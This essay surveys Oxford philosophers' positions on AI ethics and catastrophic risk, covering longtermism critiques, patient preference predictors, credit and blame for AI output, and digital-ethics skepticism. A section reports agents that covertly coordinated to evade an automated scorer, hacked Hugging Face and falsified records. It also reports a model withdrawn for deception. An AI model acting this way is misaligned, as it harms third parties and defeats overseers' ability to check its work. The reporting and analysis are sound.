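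Véliz's criticism of longtermism is weaker. She argues that comparing the present with an infinite future makes everything we do now insignificant, because adding one life to infinity changes nothing. She also argues that people could use this reasoning to justify anything, even murder. But Greaves and MacAskill use large finite numbers, so saving one person still counts, and their argument doesn't extend to violating anyone's rights. Véliz is right that numbers this large can outweigh every other consideration, but Thorstad's objections identify the errors in the numbers more precisely.

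She also said in the podcast that AI much smarter than people is very far away, and compared the fear of it to being afraid of a calculator. The first claim is a prediction, and she had argued that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going. The comparison also looks dated, because a calculator does one kind of thing, whereas AI already does some of Anthropic's research with little supervision. An agent can do serious damage without being reliable at everything, though Véliz is right that language models make errors no person would make.

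Véliz recommends responding to climate change by preparing for an uncertain future instead of trying to predict it. The same advice applied to AI would support testing systems for dangerous behaviour and planning how to shut them down, even if nobody can say whether or when they will become a threat.

### Does it matter whether AI is like us?

Harcourt approaches the subject through the philosophy of mind. In Harcourt (2025), *Expert Comment*, he objects that the term "AI" assumes people and machines both have one thing, intelligence. He thinks our idea of a human being depends on things no chatbot shares, such as having been born and knowing that we will die. *AI and humanity*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's description of the research area he works in, asks whether a machine can tell anyone anything if telling is partly a relationship between people.

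Véliz similarly argues that a chatbot offering comfort can imitate the language of empathy without feeling anything, just as it can write that apples are sweet and crunchy without having tasted one. She thinks this helps explain why people rate AI's answers as more empathetic than a human's but still choose the human.

These are good reasons not to treat a chatbot as a friend, but they don't mean it is safe, because Bostrom's argument uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning. Tasioulas calls this kind of definition impoverished, since under it a machine that killed everyone to make more paper clips could be superintelligent. Perhaps such a machine shouldn't be called superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

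The difference between people and machines matters more for digital minds. If Véliz is right that AI systems don't and can't feel anything, there is no reason to protect their welfare, and the largest estimates of the future's value can no longer count much of the population they include. Tasioulas is more cautious, and accepts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in all areas, would raise a harder version of the questions we already face about animals. But he thinks it is too speculative to be a priority, whereas the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey took seriously the chance that digital minds will exist within a few years.

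### Other views on extinction warnings

Tasioulas told Karagiannis that the technology industry often steers attention away from AI's present effects and towards "highly speculative scenarios of existential risk". He also criticised journalists for writing about a robot apocalypse. But in the same interview he called global rules "vitally necessary", partly because of the acute risk of a disastrous AI arms race between the United States and China. He wanted restrictions on AI in warfare, where systems can make terrible mistakes that no human would make, and even their designers often can't explain how they reach their results.

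He therefore took at least one possible AI catastrophe seriously. An arms race between nuclear powers could kill enormous numbers of people without any machine becoming superintelligent. He admitted that limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, but pointed out that President Kennedy negotiated a test ban with the Soviet Union despite opposition from his own military. Many people who worry about superintelligence want a treaty for much the same reason.

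Seth Lazar, an Australian philosopher, has also criticised the warnings. MINT Lab's *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI* lists him as a distinguished research fellow of the Institute. In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. However, people could misuse AI and also lose control of it. A company racing its competitors may be more likely to release a system it can't control, and in that case limiting the company's power would reduce both risks.

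Russell, the scientist whose ethics Tasioulas criticised, is now a senior fellow of the Institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in people from outside the university. Tasioulas had already hosted a lecture by Russell on provably beneficial AI in February 2025, according to OxTalks. Russell's public statements have become gloomier. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported his views in October 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had abandoned a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time".

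Others with ties to the Institute work on related questions. Carina Prunkl, who moved there from FHI, studies how people can keep meaningful control over general-purpose AI, and was lead writer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Emma Curran, a lecturer in ethics, works on what we owe to people in the far future and how to distribute risk. Thorstad, one of the sharpest critics of arguments for AI risk, was a visiting fellow in the summer term of 2026. The Institute's choice of both him and Russell suggests that it does not want to impose one view of catastrophe.

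### Where the priorities conflict

Humanistic ethics gives people plenty of reason to prevent extinction, since friendship, justice and play would all end with humanity. It also gives them reason to fear some futures that a preference utilitarian would welcome, such as one in which machines make every important decision, govern well, and give people whatever they want. Tasioulas would presumably regard this future as a disaster, because people would no longer govern themselves. It would also be a lasting loss of human control, one of the two outcomes that count as catastrophic AI risk.

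Participation also gives his followers a reason to favour slowing AI down. If progress speeds up as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, citizens will have very little time to debate each change before the next. A 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* quotes the organisers' polling, which found 64% in favour and 5% for the status quo. The Institute doesn't appear to have endorsed the statement, but the demand for public support fits humanistic ethics well.

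Public support isn't enough to protect self-government, though. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI, and he treats this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. If a majority voted to hand over power permanently, he would have to explain why that choice should bind later generations.

The clearest conflict with strong longtermism concerns sacrifices for a small reduction in risk. Suppose that giving a secret committee control over all AI development would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future, that would save

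0.001 × 10^24 = 10^21 lives

and no ordinary loss of democracy could compare. Tasioulas could reject the committee even so, because he doesn't think self-government and expected lives share a scale. If the committee would instead cut the risk by 20 percentage points, the expected saving among the eight billion people alive today would be 1.6 billion lives, and it would be very hard to defend refusing even a temporary one. The two approaches are furthest apart when the risk is small and the case for action depends on the size of the future.

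How much they disagree in practice therefore depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, which humanistic ethics can't settle. In 2022 Tasioulas set artificial general intelligence aside partly because he thought it seriously doubtful that it would arrive in the foreseeable future. That view was common then but is much harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Someone who shares his values but not his forecast has good reason to put loss of control near the top of the Institute's agenda, beside surveillance and the future of work.

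## What does the Uehiro Oxford Institute study about AI?

The Uehiro Oxford Institute mostly studies how AI affects medical decisions, work and personal relationships. Its researchers start from a choice a particular person has to make, such as whether to keep a patient alive. Julian Savulescu, who founded the centre that became the institute, argued more than a decade ago that humanity might destroy itself unless people became morally better. Little of the institute's current work on AI discusses that argument.

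### From a centre to an institute

Savulescu founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003 with support from the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese non-profit. He later left to direct the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore. Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher and founding member, succeeded him, according to the Uehiro Centre's *Welcome to our new Director*.

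The foundation then paid to replace the centre with an institute, which opened on 1 October 2024. The University of Oxford called the gift transformative but did not announce its size. The change brought the director closer to the people who run the university. Crisp sat on the board of the Humanities Division, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), whereas FHI's director had no reserved place on it. The institute also runs a part-time master's course in practical ethics, which received 108 applications for an intake of 28. The modules on AI and data are the most popular.

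Crisp's term ended in 2026. Thomas Douglas, who works on the ethics of influencing people's minds, became interim director on 1 October while the division looks for a permanent one, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*. GPI was also between directors before it closed, but the University of Oxford's *Director* (2026) advertises a permanent, full-time post, so a senior academic could take it without giving up job security.

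One of the institute's recent projects, a free online tool for museum trustees who are thinking of returning a cultural object, shows how its researchers like to work. The tool takes trustees through the main ethical questions and records their reasoning, but the trustees still make the decision.

A new project on insurance treats AI in a similar way. Suppose ten people insure themselves against an illness that costs £100,000 to treat, and one of them will get it. If nobody knows who, each can pay £10,000. If an AI system could identify that person in advance, the insurer could charge them the full £100,000, and they would gain nothing from insurance. The researchers are studying when such personalised prices are unfair and what insurers may do with people's data.

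### Predicting what a patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman called S. Six months after her heart stopped, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

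In cases like this, doctors usually ask relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Relatives find this distressing and are not very good at it. Researchers test their accuracy by asking patients what they would want in imaginary situations and asking relatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses on yes-or-no questions.

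The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, gender and background. If most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, the program would predict that S would too. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would fail to respect S, because it came from other people's values.

Earp and colleagues propose using the patient's own words. Developers would fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, which could include her emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. They could run the medical records through training more often than her shopping history to give the records more influence. Doctors and relatives could then question the resulting "digital psychological twin". It might predict that S would want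 to continue with tube feeding, even if most women her age would not. It might also estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family to decide.

Oxford was one of the institutions behind this proposal. Dominic Wilkinson, who co-wrote it, is now the institute's deputy director. Brian Earp has since moved to the National University of Singapore, and Savulescu keeps a 20% post at Oxford, so the institute now shares this work with Singapore.

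Nobody has yet finished a predictor of exactly this kind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) rely partly on a prototype that other researchers built. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) describe that prototype in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and their best method predicted preferences with 70.6% accuracy. That is only slightly above the 68% for relatives, who were answering different questions. The prototype also learned from a population survey rather than from one person's writing, so it is weak evidence for personalisation.

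The other main result comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build AI simulations of them. The simulations then answered survey questions with a reported accuracy of about 85%. Earp and colleagues point out that this would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, the simulation matches them in only

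0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

of cases, the same as the relatives. (Survey questions often have more than two possible answers, which makes 68% harder to reach.) The comparison with relatives is therefore much closer than it looks, and only a direct test on medical choices could settle it.

Heidi Mertes, one of the critics, asks why anyone should use a language model to predict people's wishes when they could write them down in an advance directive. Someone's emails about work and holidays may reveal nothing about whether they would want a ventilator, and a person who has answered detailed questions about ventilators has almost written a directive already. The title of another critique of the personalised predictor (P4) describes this problem well: *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*.

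Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigning have failed to persuade most people to complete directives, and that directives often don't cover what happens. A model might use someone's answers about strokes to predict what they would want after a car crash. Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that the model could draft a directive while the person is still well enough to correct it. Drafting is probably the most promising use, because the family would rely on something the patient had approved.

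It is also unclear what the system should predict. Some people are so afraid of needles that they would refuse an injection they need, even though they want to live. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should recommend the treatment that fits such a person's deeper values, not the one they would actually choose. That seems sensible, but accuracy tests compare predictions with the choices people say they would make, so a model that corrected for the fear of needles could score lower than one that didn't. And if the system's recommendation may override a choice the patient would have made, its supporters need to explain why that still respects the patient's autonomy.

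### Credit and blame

A healthy person might also want a model trained on their own writing to help them write, which raises the question of whether they can take credit for what it produces. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that using AI makes credit harder to earn but blame no easier to avoid. People usually earn credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, but they can be blamed just for being careless. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT deserves little praise for its good arguments. A journalist who publishes a false accusation that ChatGPT made up is still at fault for not checking it.

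When the paper appeared in 2023, Earp and Nikolaj Møller were at the Uehiro Centre, Sebastian Porsdam Mann was in Oxford's law faculty, and Savulescu was already in Singapore. They worry that AI will create "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but nobody can take credit for it. An employee who supervises an AI system might be held responsible for all its mistakes but get little credit when it does well. They recommend that journals require authors to disclose how they used AI, and they disclosed that they themselves had used ChatGPT for brainstorming.

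Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public sees things this way in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post unaided, with an ordinary language model, or with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, then skims the post and publishes it. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

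The table gives the average change in points compared with writing the post unaided.

| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the results for unaided writing in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 more points of credit for using the personalised model than for using the ordinary one.

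In all three countries in the table, using an ordinary model clearly reduced Robin's credit. With the personalised model, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. One participant said that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, Robin could take a lot of the credit. The difference in credit between the two models was clear in Britain, the United States and Singapore, but not in China. Compared with unaided writing, blame clearly changed only in Britain, where people blamed Robin more for using either kind of AI, which the researchers had not expected.

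These results fit the theory fairly well, but Robin barely reads the post in any version of the story. Someone who spends a day checking and rewriting an AI's draft has put in real effort, and the argument is consistent with giving them credit for it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would probably agree, since they think rights over a text depend on how much skill and labour went into it. The asymmetry then results from using AI with little effort, and the "entails" in their title is too strong. The asymmetry could still be very common, because saving effort is one of the main reasons people use AI.

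The experiment shows that many people make these judgments, but it can't show that the judgments are correct. If the British participants were wrong to assign extra blame for using AI, employers and courts should not do the same.

### AI in human roles

People also use AI systems as tutors, therapists and romantic companions. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that how such a system should behave depends on the role it fills. The paper has more than 60 authors, including Christopher Register, then at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. It is a work of analysis and reports no new experiment.

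The argument starts from human relationships, which involve different mixtures of care, exchange, hierarchy and sexual partnership. A manager can give an employee orders, but not vice versa. A therapist can charge for listening to someone's troubles, but it would be odd for a friend to do so. Similarly, an AI tutor should probably tell a student that her answer is wrong, even if an AI companion built on the same model would do better to listen.

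Designers can't copy all the human rules, because some of them depend on human limits. People learn not to phone a friend at 3 a.m. every night, since friends need sleep. A chatbot never gets tired, so a lonely person can talk to it at any hour. That is a benefit, but the person may become dependent on the chatbot or expect their friends to be just as available.

Some philosophers would object to any talk of relationships with chatbots. If Véliz is right that chatbots only imitate empathy, encouraging people to think of one as a friend will mislead them. Beatrice Marchegiani, who took the institute's master's course, has argued in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* that chatbots undermine their users' autonomy when users hold false beliefs of this kind.

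But rules for a role can apply to the people behind a machine even if the machine has no duties. A company that sells an AI therapist should keep conversations confidential and should not prolong the treatment to make more money. Both duties come from what therapists do, and they bind the company even though its product isn't a person. This reply works better for therapists and tutors than for friends, because part of what people want from a friend is that the friend cares about them, and no rule for companies can supply that.

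AI can also change relationships between people, which is one of the main worries about the patient preference predictor. Relatives who disagree with its prediction might feel they have to prove it wrong. J. J. Cordeiro and M. Kirjanenko, also from the master's course, argue that doctors who relied on it could become more paternalistic if they left out the people close to the patient. Earp and colleagues answer in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that families could normally choose not to use it, that doctors and relatives would remain responsible for the decision, and that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. In their original proposal, they also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritise their family's involvement after learning how often relatives guess wrong.

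This is a good answer for patients who asked for the predictor in advance, but it is less convincing for a family who first hear of it in intensive care. Once a doctor tells them the patient would probably have refused treatment, they can't easily ignore the prediction, even if it is officially just one piece of evidence.

### Unfit for the future

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argue that technology has advanced faster than human moral psychology. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could harm only a few others at a time. They developed strong feelings for their families and neighbours and much weaker ones for strangers and the distant future. They also came to feel less responsible for harm they merely allowed, or caused together with many others. These attitudes served small groups reasonably well, but they are dangerous when a few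 people could release an engineered virus or when billions each add a little to climate change.

The danger can grow even if nobody's character gets worse. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. If 100,000 people have the means, the expected number who would try is 0.01. If cheaper technology gives a billion people the means, the expected number rises to 100.

Persson and Savulescu accept that moral education can help but doubt it will be enough. They therefore want scientists to look for drugs or other biomedical treatments that could strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call this moral enhancement, and don't claim that a safe and effective treatment already exists. One early candidate was oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to make people more trusting in some experiments. In others, it seemed to make people favour their own group, one of the failings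 Persson and Savulescu want to correct.

The philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that doing good isn't virtuous if you have no choice. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone with strong moral motives still acts freely. A kind person who couldn't bring herself to torture anyone is no less free than a cruel person who is tempted to do it. Their reply seems right if a treatment works by making people care more about others, but it would not justify a device that took control whenever someone was about to commit a crime.

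The practical objections are harder to answer. The people most likely to use a weapon against everyone are among the least likely to volunteer for treatment. Even if governments made it compulsory and it worked on 99 of the 100 dangerous people in the example, the remaining person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The officials in charge would have the same moral limitations as everyone else. Moral enhancement looks more useful for problems like climate change, where it would help if most people became slightly more willing to make sacrifices.

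In 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who is now a part-time research fellow at the institute, suggested that AI could do some of this work. Their "moral AI" would advise people based on their own values and warn them when bias or tiredness might be distorting their judgment. The institute's current research is much closer to this proposal than to drugs. In November 2025 its researchers held a workshop with Akita International University in Japan, where Hazem Zohny and others discussed whether language models can reliably carry out reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

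### Work on catastrophic risk today

Persson still advises the institute, but its annual report lists no project on catastrophic AI risk. Besides insurance, its researchers are working on an algorithm that estimates the risk of depression, on whether new technology makes jobs less meaningful, and on different ways for an AI doctor to talk to patients. The institute's 2025 online public course on ethics in the age of AI covered relationships with AI, privacy, unemployment, automated moral reasoning and the environment.

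A few activities come closer. The institute held a workshop with the Cabinet Office on the ethics of decisions in COBRA, the committee that handles national emergencies in Britain. Cristina Voinea works on CAVAA, a European project about awareness in artificial systems, which overlaps with the work of former GPI researchers on digital minds. The institute's listed highlights also include the 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture, part of a series that GPI organised, in which Jacob Nebel discussed the procreation asymmetry. This is the view that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. If we have no reason to create happy people, that would weaken the longtermist case for preventing extinction.

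Persson and Savulescu's argument would apply to AI with few changes. A small number of developers could cause enormous harm, and each can tell itself that its rivals would go ahead anyway. The work on credit and blame is also relevant, because a company that carelessly released a dangerous system would be at fault even if it meant well. But the threat of blame is a poor safeguard if the disaster might leave nobody to hold the company responsible.

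The institute's practical approach also fits some risks better than others. A hospital can test a preference predictor on volunteers, compare its accuracy with that of their relatives, and stop using it if it does badly. But a developer who lost control of a superintelligent system might not be able to stop it. Ethicists who want to help with that problem would need to start with earlier decisions, such as what evidence of safety a company should have before it trains or releases a more capable system.

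## Why do scholars at the Oxford Internet Institute criticise talk of existential risk?

The best-known AI ethicists at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) think warnings of extinction are far-fetched and draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Luciano Floridi, who worked there until 2023, attacked the warnings at greatest length. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who still work there, made similar criticisms in 2023, and Wachter called one widely signed warning a publicity stunt. All three work in digital ethics, which studies the moral questions that computers and data raise in ordinary life, for example when a bank's software refuses someone a loan.

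### Agency without intelligence

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) argues that AI has made it possible to do difficult tasks well without the intelligence most people assume they require. A phone can now beat a chess master, but Floridi thinks the phone understands nothing about chess. He compares a program that plays Go and a human player to a dishwasher and a person at the sink, which both get the plates clean but in completely different ways.

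He thinks machines manage this partly because people have filled the world with sensors, devices and data that suit machines. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need to understand what a shelf is if every shelf has a barcode.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied the idea to ChatGPT. By agency he means the ability to act on the world and get better at it. A wave that knocks down a sandcastle isn't an agent, because it can't learn to knock down the next one more efficiently. A language model can improve through training, so Floridi counts it as an agent, although he thinks it processes only the statistical form of a text, not its meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes his claim that language models have no intelligence. It also disagrees that they are agents, because it would reserve the word for something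 that can act autonomously, so that what happens is up to it.

Floridi left Oxford in autumn 2023 to become the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center, according to Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023). He still holds the same view of AI. According to Moritz College of Law's lecture notice, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he argues that we should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agent it is.

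### From principles to law

In 2019 Floridi and his colleague Josh Cowls compared six prominent sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all, and found that they came down to five. AI should do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just, and people should be able to understand how it works and who is responsible for it. They called the last of these explicability. The other four come from medical ethics.

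Mittelstadt argued the same year that principles alone can't make AI ethical, because AI developers are not much like doctors. Doctors share the aim of making patients healthy and have a duty to put the patient first. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and they can lose their licence if they behave badly. An engineer at an advertising company has none of these. Two companies can both promise to be fair but mean quite different things. In the University of Oxford's *Is AI safe?*, Mittelstadt says good governance has to combine law, ethics and technical knowledge.

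He has tried to do this with Wachter, a lawyer, and Chris Russell, a computer scientist. One of their best-known ideas is a way to explain a computer's decision without revealing how the program works. Suppose a bank's software gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and four for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with 60 points. Someone who earns £40,000 and has been in their job for three years gets 52. The bank could tell them that they would have got the loan with £8,000 more income, or with two more years in the job. In general, the method looks for the altered details x′ that

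minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the applicant's real details, f is the program's decision, y′ is the decision they wanted, and d measures how much the details have changed. The applicant learns what to do differently, or what to challenge if the bank got a fact wrong. They don't learn whether the bank's rule is a fair one.

The three researchers also proposed a measure of discrimination. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a company for two kinds of job.

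| Job | Women hired | Men hired | Women's share of those hired | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Receptionist | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 18 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 30% | 59% |

Within each job the company hires women and men at the same rate, although the bottom row looks bad for women. The researchers' measure, conditional demographic disparity, averages the gap within each group of comparable applicants, so here it is zero. Someone still has to decide who is comparable. If the company's adverts steered women towards reception work, treating the two jobs separately would hide the discrimination. The researchers think courts have to make such judgments and that nobody can fully automate them. According to the Humboldt Foundation's *Prof. Dr. Sandra Wachter*, the test takes account of the standards of fairness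 that European courts use and is available on Amazon's cloud platform.

More recently, the three have argued that companies offering language models should have a legal duty to make them truthful. They worry about "careless speech", their term for confident, plausible answers that contain mistakes or leave out something important. A single wrong date does little harm, but millions of small errors could gradually make it harder to know what is true.

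Wachter leads the OII's research on these subjects, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, and is also a professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. Mariarosaria Taddeo runs a separate OII group on digital ethics and defence, so Floridi's departure didn't end this kind of work at Oxford.

### Are the scenarios implausible?

Floridi calls people who fear superintelligence Singularitarians and compares them to a church. He describes a second church, the AItheists, who say that computers can never think and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks both are wrong. In his view, AI is already changing people's lives, but "true AI" is "utterly implausible".

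Floridi accepts that a superintelligent machine is logically possible, and that we would be in deep trouble if one appeared, but he doesn't think logical possibility is enough reason to act. Someone who feels unwell and could be ill tomorrow has a reason to cancel a meeting, but the possibility of being the first immortal human isn't a reason to do anything. He recalls a colleague in his department arguing that they should take superintelligence seriously because people had wrongly thought flying was impossible. Floridi replied that the same reasoning would work for immortality.

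He also denies that progress so far is progress towards superintelligence. Today's machines have zero intelligence, he says, and adding more zeros still gives zero. On rapid growth, he quotes a joke from *The Economist* about turkeys, whose weight rose from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014, or about 1% a year. At this rate they would be as big as people in 150 years. But growth that looks exponential often slows down and stops.

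Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, wrote that humanity is not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, if such machines are even possible. Wachter put the chance of a scenario like that of the *Terminator* films at "close to zero", according to Benzinga.

Floridi's argument doesn't answer the case for catastrophic risk, which depends only on the skill at planning that Bostrom had in mind, not on intelligence in Floridi's sense. If a machine with no intelligence can beat the world champion at Go, a lack of intelligence evidently doesn't limit what a machine can do. The same sort of machine might become better than people at writing software, persuading voters or planning a war. Floridi himself expects machines to outperform us at more and more tasks. His argument about zeros may be right about understanding, but machines already have some ability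 at these tasks, and it has been rising.

The turkey example is a good reason not to extend a curve forever. But a turkey's bones and heart limit its size, whereas Floridi gives no reason to think that AI will stop improving before it becomes dangerous. His evidence from 2023 included ChatGPT's trouble with simple mathematics and with a riddle about the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. These were fair criticisms of that version of ChatGPT, but they are very little evidence about the agents that companies use now.

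Some critics target more specific claims. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), for example, re-examines two 2025 works which predict that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Doubts about such a strong prediction don't undermine Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk over a century. Bales points out that people who model risks look for failures that are plausible enough to be worth exploring or preventing, rather than inevitable ones.

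One can also accept that superintelligence could exist but think people would have many chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out several versions of this view. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof computer in the first place. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that people would notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off, though he has since become worried about people misusing AI. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have chances to intervene, but think the useful ones come before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once built, it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might persuade someone not to turn it off.

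### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be.

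OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to use a particular weakness to get into a piece of software and bring back data as proof. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, often while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible exercise. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

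The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the exercise. But they expected the automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any proof obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An early report in The Decoder described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

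This is quite close to what Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect. The agents had a harmless goal, a passing score, and broke into another company's computers to achieve it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents, so they had also interfered with one of the main ways people check on them.

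Floridi could describe the whole incident without changing his theory. He would say that the agents understood nothing, even though they acted effectively. But if hundreds of agents can organise an attack without understanding anything, that lack doesn't make them safe, and his 2022 conclusion that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded" no longer follows.

None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. The agents had been given exercises that involved hacking, so hacking was much closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent that books flights. METR describes no attempt to harm people or take control of anything in the physical world. To threaten humanity, a group of agents would need a goal that conflicted with human survival, a way to act on it outside computers, and the ability to keep going while people tried to stop them. In early 2026, METR had studied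 the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them withstand an active effort to shut them down.

The attack should change someone's estimate more if it would be surprising in a world where AI stays under control. Suppose it was three times as likely in a world where companies eventually lose control as in one where they don't. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 should then raise it to about 3 in 100, and someone who had put it at 1 in 10 should raise it to 1 in 4. The factor of three is only a guess. A critic could say that careless companies would have incidents like this in either world, which would make the factor close to one.

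The impossible exercises were a human error, and the agents communicated through a shared system that its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart. Floridi says that people are the problem, not technology, and he could fairly cite both as evidence of carelessness. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general argument of this kind, that we can deal with the danger by correcting familiar human failings, without research on superintelligence. They reply that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the advice to correct human failings is too general to act on. OpenAI's engineers would have needed to know that agents might cooperate and falsify records, and people who take the alarming scenarios seriously study those possibilities.

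METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's exact numbers therefore call for some care, but there is little reason to doubt that the attack happened, since OpenAI reported it too.

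### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Wachter and Mittelstadt mainly object that imagined catastrophes divert attention from real ones. One of their examples is recruitment software that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. They also mention false answers from ChatGPT, which a website for programmers banned, and data centres, which can use 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. Researchers had warned about such problems for years before newspapers began writing about extinction.

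Floridi makes the criticism more angrily. He calls fear of superintelligence a rich-world preoccupation and thinks it is immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios when 2.2 billion people lack safe drinking water. But clean water is also more urgent than most of what digital ethicists study, including biased recruitment software, and Floridi presumably doesn't think they should stop studying it.

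Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial, and then said how worried they were about various risks. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who saw the catastrophic headlines should have been less worried about problems like bias and misinformation.

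Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

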